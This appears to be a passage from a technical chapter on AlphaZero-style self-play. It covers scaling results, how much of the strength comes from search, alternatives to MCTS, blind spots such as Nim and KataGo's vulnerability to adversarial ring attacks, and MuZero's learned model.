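The training runs above differ in too many ways to show how extra computation affects playing strength. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying network size and training length. Perfect play is known for these boards, so Jones could measure how far each program fell short of it.

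For a given board, the best achievable strength stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training computation until it reached perfect play. On the rising part, a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of its games. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a lottery where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins, though the match may be a coincidence.

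Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. The trend was regular enough that results on small boards predicted those on larger ones, and strength rose smoothly. These results come from one game with very simple rules, on boards that a single GPU could master in under three hours.

Jones also varied the number of simulations the trained programs used during play. With ten times more training computation, a program could search about fifteen times less with no loss of strength, down to a search of a single position. The gain from training applies to every later game, whereas search must be repeated at each move.

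Neumann and Gros found in 2022 that programs trained on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of getting five in a row on a board with rotating quarters, gained a roughly constant number of Elo points each time the network's size or training computation was multiplied by the same factor. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they looked for the reason. When they ranked board positions by how often each came up in self-play, the frequencies followed Zipf's law, which also describes how often words appear in a language. In the law's simplest form, the tenth most common position appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Random play gives a similar pattern, so it comes mostly from how the game branches and has little to do with strategy.

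In Connect Four, the networks' value estimates were most accurate for the most frequent positions. These are mostly early positions, which take a conventional solver far longer to evaluate than late ones, so accuracy apparently depends more on how often a position comes up than on how hard it is to solve. Larger networks were more accurate overall.

This does not hold in some games. In checkers and in Oware, a West African game of sowing and capturing seeds, strength grew with network size up to a point and then fell. Neumann and Gros showed that the Oware programs had not reached perfect play, since other training settings produced stronger ones. In both games many different lines of play lead to a small set of endings, so some late positions turn up very often. The largest networks became better at those positions and worse at the early ones that decide games. This fits the frequency explanation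 but does not prove it, since the two games could share some other cause. Neumann and Gros used small, plain networks with 300 simulations per move, so the result may not carry over to Go or chess programs of the usual design.

### The strongest engines since

Stockfish, the chess engine that AlphaZero beat, came back by borrowing from AlphaZero's successors. In 2020 it added a small neural network that runs quickly on ordinary processors, and by 2024 its developers had removed the hand-written evaluation altogether. The network learns largely from positions that Leela Chess Zero produced in self-play, and it has never trained from scratch in AlphaZero's sense. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, which AlphaZero does not. It won most of the major engine tournaments in the first half of the 2020s, often with Leela Chess Zero as runner-up.

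In Go, KataGo has been the leading public program since about 2020, and volunteers now supply the computing power for its training. Tsai and colleagues still used it as a benchmark opponent in 2026. Self-play remains its main source of data, but its developers start some of these games from positions that people selected, often because earlier networks had misjudged them.

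## How much of the strength comes from the search?

AlphaZero uses its tree search in three ways. During self-play, the search chooses the moves, so it determines which positions the network learns from and who wins each game. The search's visit counts serve as training targets for the policy network. After training, the program searches before every move it plays against an opponent, which is called *test-time search*.

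Silver and colleagues measured the effect of test-time search on AlphaGo Zero by entering both the full program and its bare network, which played whichever move it rated most probable, in a tournament with five seconds per move. The full program reached 5,185 Elo and the bare network 3,055. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the bare network would win about five games in a million against the full program, so the estimate depends on other programs in the tournament whose strength lay in between. The bare network was still only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, which spread its search over 176 GPUs. In chess, Braun's program was rated 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move and 1,658 with no search.

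Neither figure shows whether the search was necessary for training. AlphaGo Zero's bare network reached 3,055 Elo after 40 days of training to imitate the results of searches. Without those searches, it might have ended up far weaker, or another training method might have brought it to the same level. Removing the search from a finished program cannot distinguish these cases.

The gain from search also changes during training. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) compared a 9×9 Hex program's bare network with the same network guiding an 800-simulation tree search at three points in training. The search added 481 Elo after 10 of the 450 training rounds, 244 after 230 and 171 at the end. Strong programs have less room to improve on such a small board, which may explain part of the decline. But a network that learns from the search should also benefit less and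 less from repeating it. A small gain at test time is therefore compatible with the search having made most of its contribution earlier, during training.

### Switching off one use at a time

To separate the three uses, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained variants of MuZero, which searches with a learned model, on eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, a simplified Pac-Man with changing mazes, and three tasks controlling a simulated body. Variants that did not use the full search for their training targets still looked one move ahead. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

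| Self-play moves | Training targets | Test-time moves | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| network | one-move lookahead | network | 46.7 |
| network | full search | network | 68.5 |
| full search | one-move lookahead | network | 66.7 |
| full search | full search | network | 90.3 |
| full search | full search | full search | 100 |

Most of the gain came from search during training. Each of the two uses of search in training added at least 20 points to the median on its own, and together they added about 44. Test-time search added another 10. Results varied widely between tasks, and the next table shows five of them, all without test-time search.

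| Task | Search for targets only | Search for self-play moves only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |

In Sokoban, the agent learned nothing unless the search also produced the training targets. But in Acrobot, targets from search were useless when the network chose moves without search. The learned model seems to have caused this failure, since the same variant obtained some reward when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce the agent's observations.

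Go and Acrobot were the only tasks that benefited strongly from test-time search. In Go, the agent won 72% of its games against Pachi with search and 40% without, a difference of roughly 235 Elo. AlphaGo Zero gained far more from search, 2,130 Elo, but this agent played on a small board with only 150 simulations per move. Without search, the agent also sampled its moves from its policy, whereas AlphaGo Zero always played the most probable move, so some of the 235 Elo may come from the sampling.

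Training with trees limited to two moves ahead still produced reasonable policies in Sokoban and Go, though deeper trees did better in both. Replacing PUCT below the first move with random draws from the policy made a difference only in Go. More simulations helped up to a point, but in many of the tasks too many made the policy worse. Braun found that a better search does not automatically train a better network. He had his chess program divide its simulations so that the result came closer to that of a deep search, but self-play learning did not improve.

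Extra search at test time had little effect in the seven tasks other than Go. The agents scored 7.4 percentage points higher with their usual search than with none, but 4.7 points lower with a search of 625 simulations than with the usual one. Errors in the learned model can build up over a long search, so Hamrick and colleagues also let the search use the real simulator. This change raised scores by only about 2 points over the usual search, which suggests that the model was not the main limit.

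The search depended heavily on the policy network. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search that ignores the policy prior, tries every move and picks the one with the highest value. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations try each action once. With that budget, breadth-first search did much worse than following the policy alone. This is probably because the value estimates are unreliable for moves the policy rarely plays, so choosing the highest estimate tends to select a move whose value is badly overestimated.

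### Learning from one move ahead

The program that Boige and colleagues trained on one-move targets plays this way, looking once at each legal move and taking the best. Their method, *approximate value iteration*, uses the rules to look one move ahead but has no policy network or tree search, either in training or at test time.

Suppose three legal moves lead to positions that the network values at 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1 for the opponent. They are worth −0.3, 0.4 and −0.1 to the player choosing, so the training target is the highest, 0.4. If a move ends the game, the actual result replaces the estimate. In self-play on the smaller games, the program makes a random move 30% of the time and otherwise plays the move with the highest value. The random moves lead it into both good and bad positions, which probably helps keep its values reliable for every legal move.

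Textbooks on reinforcement learning warn that training can diverge with this method because the network only approximates the values, learns from its own estimates, and learns about best play from games that contain random moves. Yet none of the 20 runs on Connect Four or the 20 on 7×7 Hex diverged. Boige and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that errors may partly cancel in two-player games. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates usually inflates values, but an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other one move earlier.

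Value iteration estimated values more accurately than every version of AlphaZero trained with 32 to 512 simulations per move, and its advantage grew over training. Both methods used the same network body. The table compares their final play, with AlphaZero using 512 simulations. A score of +1 means value iteration won every game, and −1 means it lost every game.

| | Connect Four | 7×7 Hex |
|---|---|---|
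| Score of value iteration against AlphaZero | −0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.09 |
| Network evaluations per move, value iteration | at most 7 | at most 49 |
| Network evaluations per move, AlphaZero | 512 | 512 |
| Training time, value iteration | about 2 hours | about 20 hours |
| Training time, AlphaZero | about 2 days | about 4 days |

The Connect Four score is about 45% of the available points and the Hex score is 69%. The training times are rough because the runs used different machines. Checks against perfect solvers gave similar results. In Connect Four, value iteration threw away won or drawn positions about as rarely as the strongest versions of AlphaZero, and in Hex it did so less often than any of them.

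On the larger games of Othello and 9×9 Go, value iteration improved steadily during training but still lost to a released MiniZero agent that used 200 simulations per move. On an empty 9×9 board, the value iteration program evaluates each of the 82 possible moves once, while a tree search can use dozens of evaluations on the few promising moves and look at the replies. Yet MiniZero became stronger when its values were replaced with those learned by value iteration, so Boige and colleagues suggest that search may matter more for deciding where to use computation during play than for learning good values.

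That conclusion rests on small games. Connect Four has about 10¹² positions and 7×7 Hex about 10²², against around 10¹⁷⁰ for Go, and Boige and colleagues did not try chess or full-size Go. On the two solved games they also used simple fully connected networks, while AlphaZero programs normally use networks designed for boards. A weak AlphaZero baseline could have made the new method look better than it is, but an independent AlphaZero with a convolutional network played Connect Four about as well as their baseline.

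These results are compatible with those of Hamrick and colleagues, whose agents lost more than half their score without the full search. Hamrick and colleagues removed the search from MuZero, whose other parts were designed to work with it. Their weakest variant still chose its moves with a policy network, which could learn only from one-move lookahead. Boige and colleagues dropped the policy network and had the program choose moves using its value estimates. MuZero's dependence on search therefore does not imply that every self-play method needs it.

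### Replacing Monte Carlo tree search

Two other lines of research keep a search in training but remove parts of AlphaZero's search. *Policy Gradient Search* removes the tree. A copy of the policy network plays out a line from the current position, and the value network evaluates the position where the line stops. The program then adjusts the copy to make the line's moves more likely if it ended well and less likely if it ended badly, and uses the adjusted copy in the next simulation. The adjustment method is REINFORCE, which on its own had lost to Expert Iteration in the earlier Hex experiments.

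MCTS stores statistics for each position separately, so it needs to reach the same positions repeatedly. Policy gradient search instead updates the network's weights, so simulations from one position can also affect play in similar ones. This could help in games with so many moves or chance events that simulations rarely reach the same position twice. To keep the search fast, Anthony and colleagues updated only the last layers of the network copy, which cut the computation in each update's backward pass by a factor of more than 100.

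With six trained Hex networks and 800 simulations per move, policy gradient search was on average about 20 Elo weaker than MCTS and about 65 Elo stronger than a search whose policy stayed fixed below the first move. The differences were larger between programs trained from scratch with each search. The program trained with MCTS finished clearly ahead of the one trained with policy gradient search, which was clearly ahead of the one trained with the fixed search. With 800 simulations per move, the program trained with policy gradient search beat MoHex 2.0, the strongest open-source Hex program, by 375 games to 273, although MoHex used 10,000. The program trained with the fixed search lost to MoHex by 540 games to 108. Later tests showed that the learning rate for the search's updates had been a poor choice, so policy gradient search may be able to come closer to MCTS. It still runs 800 simulations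 per move, so the result is evidence that training can work without a search tree, but not that it can work without lookahead.

Quentin Cohen-Solal's *Descent* method uses tree search without a policy network. In training, it repeatedly extends the most promising line of play until the game ends, and it passes values back with the minimax rule instead of averaging them. It then trains the value network on every position in the tree, while AlphaZero trains only on positions that occurred in the game, so each game yields many more examples. The targets can also include how quickly a player won or by how many points, which gives more information than +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

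Cohen-Solal (2026), in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, reports that Athénan, the program built on this method, consistently beat Expert Iteration and surpassed the state of the art in Hex, Othello and Arimaa without hand-made knowledge of those games. At the 2025 Computer Olympiad, Athénan entered ten of the same games as MiniZero, which used the Gumbel version of AlphaZero. Athénan won eight of those events and MiniZero won the other two, Connect6 and Outer-Open Gomoku, where players try to make a long enough line of stones. According to Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *The 2025 Computer Olympiad*, MiniZero's input for such games explicitly marks threats. Athénan's record is impressive, but Cohen-Solal and Cazenave entered the program, organised the event and wrote the report. Most of Athénan's wins came in events with only two entrants, and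 a tournament does not equalise hardware or training time.

A search that always follows the highest-valued move can miss a win. If one move leads to a certain draw, worth 0, and the network wrongly values a winning move at −0.2, the search returns to the draw forever, whereas PUCT would eventually try the winning move. Cohen-Solal (2026), in *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax*, notes that the basic form of Descent can miss a winning strategy even with unlimited time. Athénan adds completion, which tracks positions whose result is already certain so that the search can spend its time elsewhere.

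### Grandmaster chess from a single look

Some chess networks play at grandmaster level with almost no test-time search. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters that reached a blitz rating of 2,895 on the website Lichess, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Like the program of Boige and colleagues, it evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move it rates best.

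The network's training labels, however, came from Stockfish, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) points out. Stockfish searched the positions in advance and the network learned to predict its evaluations, so the training relied on another program's search. The network also did not learn from scratch. Its rating cannot be compared directly with Stockfish's 3,652 on a computer rating list, because the two figures come from different pools of opponents.

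Leela Chess Zero's searchless networks depend on search in a similar way. Its BT4 network plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone, but *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) notes that it comes from a family of networks trained by self-play with MCTS. A related network in *Chessformer* (2026) learned from a fixed set of Leela's games played with a search of 600 positions per move. In early experiments, Chessformer networks reached nearly the same strength whether the games came from convolutional networks or from other transformers. The quality of the searched play seemed to matter far more than the design of the network that played the games.

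Learning to copy a search also prepares a network imperfectly for playing without one. When the search visited two moves almost equally often, training barely penalises the network for preferring the wrong one. A program that searches during play can correct this mistake, but a searchless program plays the wrong move. The training positions also come from games played with search, so they differ from those a searchless player reaches. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) proposes to address both problems by continuing training with searchless self-play and rewarding the network for its results. It starts from the Chessformer network trained on Leela's searched games, so even a large improvement would not show whether searchless self-play could reach grandmaster strength from random weights.

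## Where does self-play leave gaps in what is learned?

A network that learns from self-play trains only on the positions its own games reach. It extrapolates to all other positions, and training does not correct it when it is wrong. These errors may not hurt the program's results in rating games, because opponents that play similarly rarely steer towards those positions either.

Nim is a simple example, in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a board with one heap of two counters and many heaps of one. With 100 single counters, the first player wins by taking the whole heap of two. That leaves an even number of counters, and each later move must remove exactly one, so the first player takes the last one. A program that knows this one opening move can beat anyone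 on this board when it moves first.

Now suppose the heap of two and 57 singles remain. The winning move is to take one counter from the heap of two, which leaves 58 singles. With 56 singles, the winning move would be to take both counters from the heap. The player must know whether the number of singles is odd or even, but a program that always opens correctly almost never reaches such a position in its own games. Zhou and Riis call a player that gets the best possible result from the normal starting position a *champion*, and one that finds the best move in every legal position an *expert*.

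Gaps are harder to close because the search seldom tries a move with a tiny prior, so the network gets little training on the positions that would show how good the move is. Noise added to the priors at the root sometimes leads the search to try such a move, but Trudeau and Bowling point out that AlphaZero chooses moves at random only near the start of a game, which leaves later positions less explored.

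### Strong play, wrong answers

Tic-tac-toe has few enough legal positions that a network can be checked on all of them. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) found that AlphaZero soon played the game optimally, yet sometimes confidently predicted a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one. The errors were largest for positions the program had rarely or never visited in training. In one position, the policy network chose the winning move while the value estimate predicted defeat. The loss function trains the two outputs on separate targets, with no term that makes them agree, and the search hides the disagreement during play.

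Connect Four and Chomp are much larger, but programs can still solve them exactly. For *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Brent Kong, Tejas Ram and Tony Yue Yu trained AlphaZero on both games and checked its moves against perfect solvers. In 60 self-play games of Connect Four, the program played one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time, but it made a mistake in every game, on average by the second move. In 56 positions reached by random moves, it agreed with the solver only 58.9% of the time.

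Those figures make the play look worse than it was, because the solver ranks faster wins higher, so a move that wins slightly later counts as a mistake. The training runs were also short, at 14,000 self-play games each. In the same game, Boige and colleagues' AlphaZero programs trained for about two days and seldom gave up a won position, so undertraining probably explains part of the gap.

In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, together with all squares below and to its right. The player who takes the top-left square loses. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to that corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. AlphaZero played this strategy without a mistake in sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. With one extra column, the arms are unequal and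 this strategy no longer works. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, AlphaZero got the first move wrong in all 120 test games. It found a winning move in 60.9% and 47.4%, respectively, of the positions that had one.

Self-play results can hide such mistakes from training. In the Connect Four games, the player to move went on to win 117 of the 814 positions that the solver rated as lost for that player. The opponent, which was the same network, missed the refutation, and AlphaZero's training labels such positions as wins.

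Kong, Ram and Yu then added a term to the loss that favours the solver's best moves, leaving the search and the value targets unchanged. In Chomp, all 60 games on the 10×11 board were now perfect, as were 34 on the 9×10 board. In Connect Four, agreement rose to 84.9% and the first mistake came about four moves later, but still no game was perfect. The same network could therefore play far better than the usual targets had taught it to, at least in Chomp. But on randomly generated 10×11 positions it missed the winning move in 6 of 35 cases, so it was closer to a champion than an expert. The method also needs a solver, which chess and Go do not have.

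### Why Nim is hard

Nim has a complete solution. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move is losing exactly when every column has an even number of 1s. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 counters (01, 10 and 11) have two 1s in each column, so the player to move is losing.

This kind of odd-or-even rule, called parity, is hard to learn from examples. Removing one counter can change who is winning, and if one heap is hidden, the others give no clue about who is ahead. In chess and Go, seeing most of the board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead.

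Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, with starting sizes of 1, 3, 5 and so on, and tested how often its value estimate predicted the correct winner.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Correct winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

In Nim with seven heaps, the policy network's top-ranked move was right hardly more often than a random choice. Yet the program's rating against its own earlier versions kept rising for about 420 training rounds before levelling off.

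Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments to find the cause. In the first, they replaced the networks with lookup tables that store a separate entry for each position. On five heaps, the tables reached about 80% accuracy, and their policy was right about twice as often as the policy network's. The self-play loop could therefore learn the game, and the network's way of generalising held it back. In the second, the program played a version of Nim in which each player owns some of the heaps, and mastered it within ten training rounds. This is weaker evidence, because the best strategy in that version is to take one counter at a time, which would be easy to learn whatever makes ordinary Nim difficult.

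*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proves that networks with a fixed number of layers and weights from a fixed, coarse scale cannot compute parity on boards of every size. The proof does not cover ordinary networks, and it concerns what a network can represent, not what it learns in practice. It does suggest showing the network the previous position as well. If that position was lost for the opponent, the player only has to restore the balance that the opponent's last move upset, and comparing the two boards shows what changed.

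In a test with 20 heaps and a million labelled examples, a network given both positions learned to do this, while one given only the current position did poorly. The labels came from the known rule, and Riis leaves open whether self-play would discover the method. Kong, Ram and Yu gave AlphaZero the three most recent positions in Chomp, and it did no better than with one.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

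Go has no perfect solver, so researchers have looked for gaps by training opponents to find them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such an opponent against KataGo. Their adversary trains much as AlphaZero does, but it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Its search uses KataGo's policy network, instead of its own, to choose the opponent's replies. The attackers must therefore be able to run KataGo's network, but do not need to see its weights.

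One adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It trained for 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It exploited a scoring technicality by passing after KataGo passed too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the Tromp–Taylor rules. When researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

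The team then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using 2,223 GPU-days, or 14.0% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won every game against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human player.

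This adversary beats KataGo but loses easily to amateurs, so a single rating scale cannot rank all three. Elo ratings predict results only when a player who beats a strong opponent also tends to beat weaker ones.

People can also exploit the weakness themselves. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the Go server KGS, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt in the same way. The trained adversary was less successful against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, so the weakness is common but its details differ between programs.

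In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many strong players had studied with it, but the team knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before.

### Trying to close the gap

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using only 32 simulations per move. Wang and Gleave's team then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move.

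Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and trained new adversaries against each:

- KataGo's own approach, which adds positions from known attacks to the training data.
- An arms race of nine rounds, in which the defender trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the new defender.
- A vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network.

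The table also includes the original attack on KataGo. All the adversaries used 600 simulations per move.

| Defender | Defender's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

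All of these adversaries won with variants of the ring attack. The variants look much alike to a person and are about equally easy to answer, but a network that had learned to stop one often lost to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. It gave away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevented it from recapturing. The adversary that exploited this weakness won 91% of games against the network at 512 simulations per move, after training with 6% as much compute as KataGo had used.

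KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness arises because convolutional networks learn a local test of whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. But a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, since a program that only plays opponents that match it in strength and reasoning may never explore such positions. Their experiment does not rule out a general weakness of deep networks, or the possibility that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

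In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them, so faster ways of finding attacks could make this defence practical. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches directly for situations where a given program fails, without training an adversary. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo has trained on more attack positions since the first defence, but it is still unknown how well its 2026 networks would resist a new adversary.

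### Starting from other positions

KataGo's developers chose their extra starting positions by hand, after people had found the attack. Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, automatically stores positions in an archive and restarts some games from them. Every game begins with the usual random moves, wherever it starts, so exploration also reaches the middle and end of the game. Restarted games are also shorter, so the same amount of play produces more results, which gives the value estimate more independent labels.

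One version of Go-Exploit's archive holds positions from earlier games. Another holds positions that the search examined, including ones that never occurred in a game, because errors there also affect the search's choice of move. On Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit learned faster than AlphaZero and beat it in direct matches. But these tests measured wins, so they don't show whether the program made fewer errors in rare positions. Because the program fills the archive from its own games and searches, the archive may also contain few positions like KataGo's rings.

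Grupen and colleagues tried to reduce value errors in two other ways. During training, their program sometimes chose its move by looking one step ahead with the value estimate, which forces the policy and value outputs closer together. For each position, it also added to the training data the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy whose value estimate differed most from the original's. Across several small games, these changes cut value errors on unfamiliar positions by up to 50%.

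*Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) tests AlphaZero on a different board from the one it trained on. Players try to get four in a row on a 7×7 grid with one blocked square, and the first player can always force a win. AlphaZero trained for two weeks with the centre square blocked, then played with the block moved one step diagonally. Plain MCTS and a minimax program with a hand-written evaluation could still win as first player, but AlphaZero could not.

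The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaZero because the block was in the same place in every training game, so the network could not learn what a block does elsewhere. It generalised better when trained with at least two block positions, and better still with more. For some block positions, a longer search at test time was not enough.

### How much can search repair?

Search corrects many of the network's mistakes. In a chess position that Zhou and Riis describe as a disguised game of Nim, Leela Chess Zero's policy network gave a losing pawn move a 50.4% prior, but the search found the winning move after a few simulations. In one six-heap Nim position, the only winning move received 0.3% of the visits after 1,024 simulations and 99.1% after about 4 million. One new adversary beat the Go program that had been through the arms race in 81% of games when the program used 512 simulations per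 move, but in only 4% when it used 4,096.

More search does not help if the policy network keeps directing it to the wrong moves. In a five-heap Nim position, the network gave a losing move a 97.4% prior. The value estimate correctly rated that move as lost, yet the only winning move received about one visit in 65,536 simulations and about nine in 4 million. At most 2,880 positions can arise from there, so checking them all would have found the win almost immediately.

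Zhou and Riis also cite a chess position in which Leela Chess Zero missed a forced mate in five after searching more than a million positions, although its policy network had given the first move a prior of 16.5%. The search probably went wrong later in the mating sequence. Alpha-beta search would normally find such a mate almost at once.

The argument that no player is perfect best excuses the mistakes in Connect Four, some of which are only slower wins. It is a weaker defence of KataGo, because amateurs can learn to avoid the blunders it makes against the ring attack. Even with 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games to the adversary.

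## Can it work without being given the rules?

AlphaZero's search needs an exact simulator of the game that can return to the current position before each new simulation. This is easy in chess, because the program can copy the board. A robot that pushes a cup off a table cannot return to the moment before the push and try a gentler one. It would need an exact simulator of the cup, the table and its own arm, and few real tasks have one. Atari games run on a computer, but the standard benchmark gives the player only the screen and the score.

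A program can instead learn a model of its surroundings from experience. Earlier systems of this kind mostly trained a network to predict the next screen image. Searching through predicted images is slow, and the network uses much of its capacity on details that don't affect play. On Atari, these systems performed much worse than programs that used no model.

### Searching in a hidden state

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which predicts only the quantities that the search uses: the reward, the policy and the value. *Nature* published the work in 2020. MuZero has three networks:

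- The *representation network* turns recent observations into a *hidden state*, which is an array of numbers.
- The *dynamics network* takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs the next hidden state and the reward for that action.
- The *prediction network* takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value estimate, like AlphaZero's network.

The hidden state does not have to resemble the screen or the board. In Atari, the input is the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions, about 1.2 million numbers, while the hidden state has 9,216.

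Suppose MuZero is playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. The representation network computes a hidden state from the recent screens, and the search selects the action "left". The dynamics network outputs a new hidden state and a predicted reward of 1, for a broken brick. The prediction network estimates the new state's value as 20. The search adds the state to its tree and records 1 + 0.997 × 20 = 20.94 as its first estimate for "left", where 0.997 is the discount for one step. A later simulation can continue from the stored hidden state by applying the dynamics network again. MuZero takes no action in the real game until the search has finished.

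Atari scores have no fixed range, so a value of 20.94 would far outweigh the exploration bonus in PUCT. MuZero therefore rescales the values in each tree so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If the values run from 15 to 25, 20.94 becomes about 0.59.

### Training the model

To train the networks, MuZero picks a position from a stored game and runs its model forward along the next five actions that it actually played. At each step k, it compares its predictions with what the game and the searches produced:

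$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left( l^{\text{reward}}_k + l^{\text{value}}_k + l^{\text{policy}}_k \right) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The reward target is the number of points the program actually scored, and the policy target is the search policy at that point in the game. In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari, it is the sum of the rewards over the next ten steps and the search's value for the position reached after them, discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step. If the program scored one point on the fourth step and the search valued the position after the tenth at 20, the target would be 0.997³ + 0.997¹⁰ × 20 ≈ 20.4.

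The prediction at the fifth step depends on all the earlier steps, so training on its error adjusts all three networks. If the ball's direction determines whether the program scores four steps later, training pushes the representation network to include that direction in the hidden state, but gives it no reason to include the background colour.

MuZero checks for illegal moves only in the actual position. Deeper in the tree the search can select an illegal move, but the network soon learns to give such moves almost no probability because they never occur in its games. The search can also run past the end of a game, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result there.

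The phrase "without knowledge of the rules" therefore applies to the search. MuZero still receives the current legal moves and the winner from the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues also built some knowledge of each game into the design. They encode a chess move by its start square, its target square and any promotion, and give the chess network the last 100 positions so that it can predict draws.

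### Board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although its networks used only 16 residual blocks per position in the tree, compared with AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each application of the dynamics network adds to the analysis of the position, so states deeper in the tree benefit from the earlier computation. In Go, search with the learned model worked as well as search with the exact rules, even at ten seconds per move, though searches in training had taken only about a tenth of a second.

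MuZero then trained separately on each of 57 Atari games, using 50 simulations per move. A *human-normalised score* sets random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%. R2D2 and LASER, neither of which used a model, were the best earlier programs for the amount of experience each had.

| Program | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
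| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

Twenty billion frames is more than ten years of continuous play. MuZero Reanalyze uses a hundredth as many. It reruns the search on old positions with the newest network, which gives new training targets without playing more games.

Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go. Scores levelled off at about 100 simulations, and the policy network played well without any search. This agrees with experiments by Hamrick and colleagues, in which search mattered mostly during training.

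### Games with rare rewards

The median hides a few games in which MuZero learned almost nothing.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,061 | 0 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 1,971 | 0.4 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 5,323 | 15,300 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room full of hazards to reach a key before scoring. A program that has never scored trains its model to predict zero reward and zero value everywhere. The search then rates every move equally and returns roughly the network's own prior, which the network is trained to copy. PUCT's exploration bonus does not solve this, because it only spreads simulations around a learned model that predicts no reward.

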